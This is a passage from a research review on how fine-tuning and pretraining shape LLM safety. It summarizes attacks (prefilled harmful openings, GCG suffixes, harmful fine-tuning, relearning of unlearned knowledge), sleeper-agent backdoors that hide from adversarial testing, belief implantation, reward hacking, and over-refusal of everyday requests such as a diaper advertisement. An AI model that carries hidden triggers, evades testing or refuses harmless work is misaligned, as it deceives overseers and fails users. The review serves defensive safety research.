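Their remedy was to write those missing examples. Each "safety recovery example" combines a harmful instruction x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r, and the model trains to make the refusal likely even at that point:

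$$\min_\theta \; -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

In half of the cases k is zero, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the other half it is a random number up to 100. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on just 256 such triplets, mixed with ordinary instructions to which the model learned to give its old answers. The divergence rose at later positions, and the attack success rates fell:

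| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The GCG result shows that deeper alignment is not enough on its own. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, says in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that it is necessary but not sufficient.

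Some later theoretical work attributes more of the problem to the training method. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that all token-by-token training, whether supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or reinforcement learning, gives early tokens a stronger learning signal than late ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a related result, that the signal is small wherever the preceding words already make the next one predictable. For example, a base model can already predict most of what follows "I apologize, but I cannot", so it learns little from the rest of the refusal. This also explains why recovery examples work, since a refusal is hard to predict after the first lines of a harmful answer. Pretraining also works token by token, so the argument doesn't favour intervening at that stage instead.

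Results from 2026 also suggest that safety training is shallow by default but that developers can make it deeper. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), presenting preference data in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as the standard method, including deep into the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports high divergence throughout the response after training a model to reason about safety. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would continue bad behaviour that someone else had started for them. GPT-5.2 avoided it about 94% of the time and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 92%, compared with 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku, and a model's release date predicted its score better than its size did. However, the weakness remains, and *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which covers 40 open and commercial models, still warns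 against letting users set the beginning of a response.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless customer data can weaken a model's refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 versions of eight chat models, fine-tuned on five ordinary datasets. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, although a linear probe on the network's internal activations could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

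The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. Two sets of general instructions with helpful answers typically raised compliance by 22 points, and a set of coding instructions by 15. Medical exam questions and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K mostly had little effect, although GSM8K weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. The pretraining studies by Maini and Sam and their colleagues use GSM8K to test benign fine-tuning, so their test may be a mild one for many models. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that GSM8K substantially damaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Cao and colleagues found almost no damage to the same model from the same dataset. Differences in the training settings could explain this.

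The problem depends partly on the choice of fine-tuning data, so it isn't entirely inherent in fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues gave each model the same amount of training on every dataset and got very different results. *Beyond Safe Data* cites a theory that models revert towards what they learned in pretraining because the pretraining data are so much larger, but Cao and colleagues' results show that this can't be the whole explanation. *DataShield* (2026) finds large differences even within a single dataset. Models fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples that it ranked as least risky sometimes became safer than they had been before.

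Mixing safe responses into the customer's data also helps if the responses are good. In *DataRx* (2026), a small number of examples from one safety dataset greatly reduced the attack success rate after training on GSM8K. Adding more examples from a noisier dataset made the model less safe. Over-refusal generally rose as safety improved.

Qi and colleagues changed the training objective instead. Their version of fine-tuning multiplies the learning signal at each token position t by a weight

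$$w_t = 2\sigma\big(\beta_t\,[\log \pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})]\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes a training token more likely than the original chat model did. They set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and to 0.1 after the fifth. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was, the weight is about 0.02 in the opening and still 0.89 later on, so the model can learn its new task but can't easily change how it begins a response. Ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset of summaries raised Llama 2's attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, compared with 3.2% for the constrained version, and the summaries were nearly as good.

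All of these measures depend on whoever does the later training. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can screen its customers' data and choose the training objective, but a developer that releases an open-weight model can do neither. It can still prepare the model in advance. The model trained on recovery examples lost less of its safety under benign fine-tuning than the original did, though adversarial fine-tuning could still break it. Of the problems that critics raise, the loss of safety under later training is the one most plausibly inherent to fine-tuning.

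### Planted behaviours that survive retraining

Red-teaming can fix only the failures it finds. In the Sleeper Agents study of 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well except when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this hidden behaviour (a backdoor) could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the developer provokes the bad behaviour and trains the model out of it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then looked safer than it was, because it behaved well when testers attacked it but still behaved badly when the real trigger appeared.

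This is partly a fault in the data, because training examples that contain attacks but not the trigger reward a model equally for dropping the behaviour and for showing it only when the trigger is present. Developers can't easily correct this, since they can't write examples for a trigger they don't know about.

Later work has overcome that problem in some cases. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a two-step defence. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger and a harmless response, then trains the model to unlearn it. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors and the second removed almost all of the rest. Fine-tuning erased fewer backdoors, about 36%, when up to four were planted together. But in groups where the defender knew one backdoor and removed it, 52 of the 60 others disappeared too.

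These results weaken the case that the 2024 finding applies to fine-tuning in general. They don't overturn it, because a defence that misses one planted behaviour in eight gives little assurance against a deliberate attacker. The agents had also learned their backdoors through fine-tuning, and behaviour learned from pretraining text might be harder to remove.

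## What fine-tuning changes in pretrained knowledge

When fine-tuning stops a model from doing something, the ability may be gone or may remain in the network unused, and the model's answers look the same in both cases. Qi and colleagues traced the weakness of refusals to the first few tokens of a response. Other researchers have looked inside the network or trained it further to see which abilities return.

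### A wrapper over an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with models so small and simple that they knew exactly what each one could do. They built some with Tracr, which turns a short program directly into a network's weights. They trained others on tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs in a string generated by a formal grammar.

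Jain and colleagues took a model pretrained almost entirely to count a's and fine-tuned it to count b's. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting a's as before and adding one. If f is the old ability to count a's, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g adds one. They call g a "wrapper".

They looked for the wrapper by pruning, or deleting, the neurons whose removal most improved the old task. After gentle fine-tuning, at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough for the model to count a's again, and it got worse at counting b's. This suggests that fine-tuning had not destroyed the ability to count a's, since deleting neurons could hardly have restored it. A linear probe could also still read the number of a's from the activations.

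The third test was reverse fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained the model on its old task again. If b's had been common in pretraining, the model recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. If they had been rare, it took about 3,000, a much smaller gap from the 4,500 needed by a control model that started out counting b's. Fine-tuning did change the network's internal computation when the learning rate was ten times higher and the data had no shortcut. So fine-tuning seems to produce a wrapper when the learning rate is low and an old ability is nearly good enough for the new task, but not in every case.

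Jain and colleagues also tested small language models that write simple stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The most effective of three recipes cut the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a model that had never trained on twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate used to remove the twists. It was 31% for the model new to twists after the same number of steps.

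### Toxic components that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, moved from toy tasks to toxic language, in a medium-sized version of GPT-2. Part of each layer in such a network adds up a large number of fixed vectors:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here x is the model's activations at the current token. Each value vector vᵢ makes certain words more likely, and its key kᵢ determines how strongly it does so for a given x. The function σ is close to zero when x points away from the key. The researchers trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments and then searched for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of these vectors promoted swear words or insults.

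They then applied direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference tuning, to pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors and the rest of the network had hardly changed. But many tiny changes in the earlier layers added up to move x away from the toxic keys, which made the toxic vectors less active. When the researchers multiplied just seven of those keys by ten, toxicity went back up to 0.458 and the text was no less fluent.

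The change was spread across the whole network, whereas the change Jain and colleagues found was in a handful of neurons. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because preference tuning includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

Both studies are old and used models far smaller than any current assistant. They are also hard to repeat at scale, because nobody has a full list of what a large model can do. Some newer work on weights is at least compatible with them. In *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, He and Cao (2025) found that, roughly speaking, instruction tuning and training on long reasoning traces stretch the weight matrices by nearly the same factor in every layer and rotate them consistently. They argue that this regularity explains why post-training depends on abilities from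 pretraining.

### The pull of the larger dataset

Later training often brings back the old behaviour, which may still be present after fine-tuning. To explain why, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to their pretraining distribution when further training disturbs them. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text. A good code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten. The training loss is therefore proportional to the length of the compressed file.

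A model has limited capacity, so it can't compress everything equally well. It saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset best, much as a region might invest in its one big city before its villages. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the much smaller alignment data and D₃ a still smaller dataset that someone adds later. Ji and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

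where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the first two datasets, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". For the smaller Olmo 3, k is about 130. A little extra training should then damage the model's fit to its post-training data on the order of 130 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

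The proof needs some strong assumptions. It allows only two possible tokens, and it assumes that the model captures the data perfectly down to a fixed depth and nothing beyond. It also assumes that the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, with a few very common texts and a long tail of rare ones. Ji and colleagues name this last assumption as the main theoretical limitation. A bigger problem may be that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, while developers train on them in order. If only dataset size mattered, it would be hard to see how less than 1% of the tokens could turn a base model into an assistant.

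Ji and colleagues saved Llama models at three points during supervised fine-tuning and trained each version on answers from the others. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse, though sometimes only slightly (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). They also fine-tuned models on up to 10,000 safe examples and then on unsafe ones. The more safe examples a model had seen, the faster its safety fell at first, before it levelled off. This effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining.

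Cao and colleagues' results showed that the size of the datasets can't be the whole explanation. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds another difficulty by showing that fine-tuning, too, can leave something behind after its effect on behaviour has disappeared. In that study, a model was trained on positive film reviews, then trained in the opposite direction until its behaviour returned to the starting point. It still gave the positive reviews a higher probability than the original model did, with an average log-probability per token of −2.874 against −3.000 after the longest first stage. Models with more of this earlier training also became positive again faster.

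### New facts from question-and-answer pairs

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tests whether fine-tuning can add knowledge that pretraining didn't supply. To find out what a model already knew, Gekhman and colleagues asked the base version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, simple factual questions, using ten different prompts for each question and sampling many answers. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

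The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it now gave wrong answers to questions it had been able to answer before. A simple linear formula captures most of this:

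$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

The two N's are the numbers of known and unknown training examples the model has learned so far, and |D| is the size of the dataset. If half the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should get about 41% of test questions right. Once it has also learned the unknown half, its accuracy should fall to about 36%. The damage was worst when all the training facts were unknown. Accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% at its peak to 55.8% after 50 passes.

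The most useful training examples were facts that the model got right only some of the time. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use what it learned in pretraining. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reviews later controlled studies that found the same rise in hallucination in long answers and in general instruction data.

The hallucinations that fine-tuning encourages may be avoidable. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats them as a result of ordinary forgetting, in which new facts interfere with old ones. Its remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its own earlier outputs, which lets it learn new facts with fewer hallucinations about old ones. But learning a fact in one form doesn't guarantee that a model can use it in another. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites the finding that a model fine-tuned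 on "A is B" doesn't learn that B is A.

### Beliefs from synthetic documents

Short question-and-answer pairs are a poor way to teach a model a fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic documents instead. For each of 24 false claims, language models wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture with the next-token loss. The model had already been trained as an assistant, but this further training took the same form as pretraining.

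One false claim in the fine-tuning documents was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Besides asking the model for the temperature, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. On most claims, the trained models used the false fact in these tasks. They usually kept to it even when the prompt warned that they had just been fine-tuned on something false, and when another model argued against it for four turns. Putting the claim in a persuasive prompt instead worked about as well at first, but the model often gave it up when challenged. A method that edits particular weights did poorly throughout. Variety in the documents mattered a lot, since training on paraphrases of a single description generalised less well.

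The method worked less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text. When Slocum and colleagues examined the activations, ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, caught all but the most plausible. The probe may be picking up some quirk of synthetic text, so this doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the claims. A new belief doesn't necessarily erase the old fact, either. A Qwen model trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was the common advice, then settled on 450°F.

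An implanted belief can be fairly robust in conversation and still not control what a model learns from later training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept whatever facts a prompt supplied. Under repeated push-back, those beliefs gave way more easily than beliefs learned from 10,000 documents about a single fact. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to use an implanted belief for safety. Its 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The hope was that a model with this belief could later learn to cheat on tasks without becoming misaligned in other ways, but it became misaligned anyway.

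### How much unlearned knowledge comes back

The opposite task is removal. Unlearning methods fine-tune a model to lose particular knowledge, for example by raising its loss on the unwanted text while keeping the loss low on everything else. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set a strict standard for success. Suppose the fact is that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should look no different. In symbols, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y should be zero:

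$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Nobody can directly measure whether unlearning removes facts from a large network's weights, so Deeb and Roger tested whether the facts could be recovered. They collected sets of 785 facts that were as independent of each other as possible, such as the years of historical events, and had Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event tells a model almost nothing about the year of another, so if the model could recall the facts left out of retraining, they must have still been in the weights.

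Retraining brought back most of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. For knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned model's accuracy after this attack was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This was true of all three unlearning methods, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other abilities. Even when more aggressive unlearning cut general accuracy to 25%, about what guessing would give, most of the supposedly forgotten years were recoverable.

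Facts the model learned in fine-tuning behaved differently. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays for invented people and then had it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, the attack recovered less than 35%. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one such dataset. If they are right, researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just taught the model will overestimate how well it works on pretrained knowledge. A low recovery rate also doesn't prove that the facts were removed, since a method could hide each one in a different part of the network.

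Newer unlearning methods still don't fully prevent fine-tuning from restoring forgotten knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a small number of related examples fully restored it, while unrelated examples didn't. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that even harmless data can bring it back, and attributes this largely to similar sentence structure. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that most methods change only the dominant directions in a model's activations, which further training easily restores. Its method also changes the minor directions, and in its tests much less of the biology and cyberattack knowledge came back.

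### Distilling an unlearned model

One approach does make removal last much longer, but it involves training a new network. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first set up a best case for unlearning. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a second model, called the oracle, on only the English text. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.

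Next they trained both on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it far faster than the oracle did, so two models with the same outputs can have very different knowledge in their weights. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle in the same way, and it learned Korean as slowly as the oracle did.

Distillation trains one model to copy another's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. In practice, developers have no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a fresh network. The new network learned the desired behaviour but little of the hidden Korean. In some runs, it was nearly as slow to relearn Korean as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

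A fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where N is random noise and β sets its scale. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both α and β at 1 the network is entirely random. More damage made relearning slower and the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on filtered data for 60% to 80% of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. But that compute comes on top of the original pretraining. A developer who knows in advance what to leave out, and can find it in the data, would do better to filter first.

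The result was weaker on a real pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B. With questions about dangerous biology and cyberattacks, the method slowed relearning but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by nearly 5%. Some other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. Nobody knows yet how much distillation a frontier model would need.

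### Who can train the model next

Fine-tuning can readily change which knowledge a model uses, the form of its answers and its disposition, and can even override motives taught in midtraining. With enough varied text, it can also change some beliefs. But it usually leaves the stored knowledge in place, and how much this matters depends on who can train the model next. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the unlearning methods it tested withstood fine-tuning attacks. A company that keeps its weights private can address this inexpensively by saving the change that unlearning made to the weights and adding it again after each customer's fine-tuning. In the tests, this lowered scores on dangerous biology even when the customer's data was the text that the model was supposed to forget.

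## Refusals and rewritten harmful text in pretraining

If fine-tuning mostly leaves pretrained abilities in place, a developer may want the model to learn to refuse while it is still learning those abilities. Maini and colleagues tried this in *Safety Pretraining*. Their work is the closest so far to putting red-team data into pretraining, although their harmful requests lack the disguises used in WildJailbreak.

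The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The model card for the finished model, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, gives a total of 600 billion tokens, about a tenth as many as for the smaller Olmo 3 model. They also had language models write over 100 billion tokens of safer text based on harmful web pages.

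### From a harmful page to training text

A page with mild swearing gets a safety score of 1, one with stereotypes or a passing mention of self-harm gets a 3, and one with hate speech or criminal instructions gets a 5. Maini and colleagues left pages that scored 0 unchanged, rewrote those that scored 1 to 3, and built refusals from those that scored 4 or 5.

Some of the models Maini and colleagues tried as scorers greatly overrated harm. One gave 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The pair of classifiers they chose still marked many harmless pages as slightly unsafe, which they accepted because they cared most about catching harmful text. Some harmful text probably got through anyway. According to *Beyond Safe Data*, the classifier they released catches 70% of unsafe chatbot responses, compared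 with 91% for a newer open one. However, that test did not use web pages, and Maini and colleagues paired their classifier with a second one.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote each page using one of several prompts, chosen at random. The formats included a podcast for schoolchildren, a textbook chapter, a script for a children's video and a conversation between parent and child. The prompts also required every sentence to be harmless out of context. The model turned the page with the Duluth lynching postcard into a conversation. The parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and had to do with racism, which the original page never mentions.

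The rewrite isn't entirely faithful, however. The child describes people hanging from trees, but the original text doesn't mention trees. The opening of the conversation also leaves out Duluth, the year and the number of victims. More errors like these are likely, because a fairly small model generated so much text.

If the forum post about tricking pensioners scores 4, it instead becomes a dialogue in which a user asks for a phone script and the assistant refuses. The assistant acknowledges the request without judging the user, declines, explains the harm and perhaps offers to help with something else. The researchers then replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher, which makes the refusals more varied. They call this dataset RefuseWeb. They also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral, which form the Moral Education dataset.

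In the version with harmfulness tags, the original post can stay in the training data too, with the special marker scattered through it.

### How SafeBeam uses the marker

Ordinary beam search writes several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. SafeBeam adds a check on the marker. Let y be one of the texts so far, t a possible next token, y′ the text with t added, and τ the marker. For each y′ the procedure computes two numbers:

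$$s(y') = s(y) + \log P_\theta(t \mid y), \qquad r(y') = P_\theta(\tau \mid y')$$

SafeBeam gives each candidate two scores: s, the log-probability of the whole continuation, and r, the probability that the marker would come next. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest r, then keeps the k candidates with the highest s from the rest.

This works because of where the marker appears in training. It takes up about 5% of the positions in harmful text and never appears in safe text, so a model that has learned the pattern well should predict roughly

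$$P(\tau \mid y') \approx 0.05 \times P(\text{the text is harmful} \mid y')$$

Ranking candidates by r is therefore much the same as ranking them by how likely they are to belong to a harmful page. Here is a made-up example with k = 2, after the words "To get someone's bank password,":

| Next word | Log-probability (s) | Chance of the marker (r) |
|---|---|---|
| call | −1.1 | 0.040 |
| pretend | −1.4 | 0.045 |
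| thieves | −2.2 | 0.020 |
| never | −2.9 | 0.004 |

Ordinary beam search would continue with "call" and "pretend". SafeBeam drops both and continues with "thieves" and "never", which could easily begin a warning.

SafeBeam only compares candidates with each other, so if every candidate is harmful, it still keeps the less harmful half. It also needs an extra prediction for every candidate, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch it off.

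### Where the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% comes from

Right after pretraining, the ordinary model continued 44% of harmful openings, and the safety-pretrained model continued 11%. Both then had the same kind of post-training, on general conversations and safety data that included WildJailbreak. Maini and colleagues say this brought the attack success rate close to zero for all their models. They also say the ordinary model's rate later nearly quadrupled to its final level, which implies that it was about 10% right after post-training.

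The models differed more after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The ordinary model's attack success rate rose to 38.8%, compared with 8.4% for the safest model. These figures measure how well safety survives harmless fine-tuning, not how safe the models were right after post-training. The conference abstract by Maini and colleagues reports them as results on standard safety benchmarks without mentioning the mathematics training.

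Maini and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The last column is the average over nine general benchmarks, where they reported it.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% | not given |
| With moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
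| With the marker added | 8.4% | not given |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. The researchers think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. In their figures, moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten pages, although they say moral education brought the largest gain. It might have done more if it had come first. The 8.4% presumably also depends on SafeBeam, because the marker has much less effect without it.

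General ability hardly changed on average. The model with refusals and moral education scored slightly lower than the ordinary model on mathematics problems (4.7% against 7.0%) and trivia (33.3% against 35.2%), and slightly higher on some common-sense tests.

These results show that the added text makes safety more durable, but most of them give little evidence about whether the text has to come during pretraining. The ordinary model didn't see the RefuseWeb dialogues or the moral education articles at any stage. A developer could add the same texts during midtraining or fine-tuning, but Maini and colleagues didn't try that. The 2023 experiment had the same problem with timing and amount.

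They did test timing for the marker. When it was first introduced in fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, the attack success rate after GSM8K was about 30%, compared with about 8% when it was in the pretraining data. They conclude that post-training can't undo what a model has already learned. Pretraining still looks better, but by less than the gap between 30% and 8% suggests, because the 8% model seems to be the full recipe, whose rewritten pages, refusals and moral education had already lowered the rate to 20.0%. The marker lowered the rate from 38.8% to about 30% when introduced in fine-tuning, a relative cut of 23%, and from 20.0% to 8.4% when introduced in pretraining, a relative cut of 58%.

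### Tougher tests of the same models

Cao and colleagues' results showed that GSM8K can be a mild test. *Beyond Safe Data* instead fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful requests with harmful answers, mixing in a few examples from the model's original fine-tuning data as a simple defence. The attack success rate rose above 75%, and it stayed above 60% even with SafeBeam. GCG and supplying the opening words of a harmful answer also worked well against SafeLM. Pretraining on refusals and rewritten text therefore seems to protect a model when a customer fine-tunes it on mathematics, but not when someone deliberately attacks it.

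O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models, one pretrained on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples was only slightly less effective against the filtered model than against the ordinary one, and putting worked examples of harmful answers in the prompt was much more effective against the filtered model. Both models resisted GCG fairly well, and circuit breaking protected both. These results fit the ablation in which filtering alone made things worse, and they support O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for a general willingness to comply. They caution that results from such small models may not hold for large ones.

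The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Maini and colleagues found that safety pretraining made models slightly more helpful on a sample of 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. But *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM refused some everyday requests. It declined to help with an advertisement for diapers and to write a travel plan for Japan in a Shakespearean style, the latter on the grounds that it wasn't culturally appropriate. SafeLM's answers to ordinary requests were helpful 89% of the time, compared with 94% for a model with no safety pretraining. It also followed precise formatting instructions about half as often (13% against 27%). The two models had different post-training data, which could explain part of the gap.

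### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Maini's, reused the rewritten pages, refusals and tags but varied when they entered the training data. Until then, the model trained only on text rated safe. In one run they were never added, which amounts to plain filtering. The team tested each model with ordinary sampling, in which it picks at random from its ten most likely next tokens, and again with SafeBeam.

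| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | around 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The paper gives slightly inconsistent figures for the best start in the test after GSM8K with ordinary sampling: between 20% and 60% in the abstract, roughly 20% in the results section, and 0% or 20% in a figure caption. The safest reading is 20%, since all three include it.

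The pattern for SafeBeam makes sense because the search depends on how well the model has learned to predict the marker, and a model trained with the marker from the first token has the most examples to learn from. The pattern for ordinary sampling fits Sam and colleagues' hypothesis that very early safety data can interfere with learning language.

With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted the GCG attack much better than the one that started at 0%. The researchers call this surprising, because SafeBeam otherwise works best with the earliest start. With ordinary sampling instead of SafeBeam, the start time made no noticeable difference to GCG resistance.

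Starting earlier still means training on more safety data. A model that starts at 0% trains on the modified data for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% does so for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter too, because more of this data didn't consistently make the models safer. That doesn't quite follow, because there could be a best amount of safety data, and a model that started at 0% might have had too much. Giving each model the same number of safety tokens at different times would settle whether timing matters.

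### What the linear probes found

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes on final-layer activations to separate safe from unsafe web pages. The probes did best on models that had the interventions from the start. The advantage was slight without the marker and much clearer with it.

The result with the marker is less informative than it looks. A language model computes the probability of the marker from its final-layer activations h and a fixed vector u for each token in its vocabulary:

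$$P_\theta(\tau \mid h) = \frac{e^{u_\tau \cdot h}}{\sum_v e^{u_v \cdot h}}$$

To predict the marker only after harmful text, the model has to move h along the direction of u_τ when the text is harmful. A linear probe detects this kind of direction. The probe's labels also came from the scoring system that helped decide where to put the markers. The probes confirm that the training worked, and they help explain why SafeBeam benefits from an early start. But with ordinary sampling, the models with the cleanest separation weren't the safest.

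Early interventions didn't damage general ability. The average score over seven benchmarks was 37.2% when interventions started at 0% of pretraining, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with safe-only text. Most of the difference came from trivia questions, where the score was 12.7% with the earliest start and about 6% with a start at 60% or no interventions. One plausible reason is that rewritten pages keep facts that filtering removes, though Maini and colleagues saw almost no such loss from filtering.

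With ordinary sampling, starting at 0% or 20% also slightly reduced over-refusal of harmless everyday requests. With SafeBeam, starting earlier slightly increased refusals of these requests, but more of the remaining answers were helpful.

### The same reflections early and late

A newer method gives somewhat cleaner evidence on timing. In *synthetic persona pretraining alignment from token zero*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of principles for an AI assistant and had a language model comment on web pages in that assistant's voice. They appended these short moral reflections to 10% of the pretraining documents without changing the documents themselves. In 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, including reflections from the start of pretraining cut the average attack success rate over five tests by 63%, to 1.7%. Removing the pages that Maini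 and colleagues' classifier scored at 3 or above, about 5% of the text, had no clear benefit.

Adding reflections late in training worked almost as well as adding them from the start. The error bars overlapped, and a commenter pointed out that the difference came mainly from one test on which the ordinary model already scored 0%. The team agreed that its safety tests were close to saturated.

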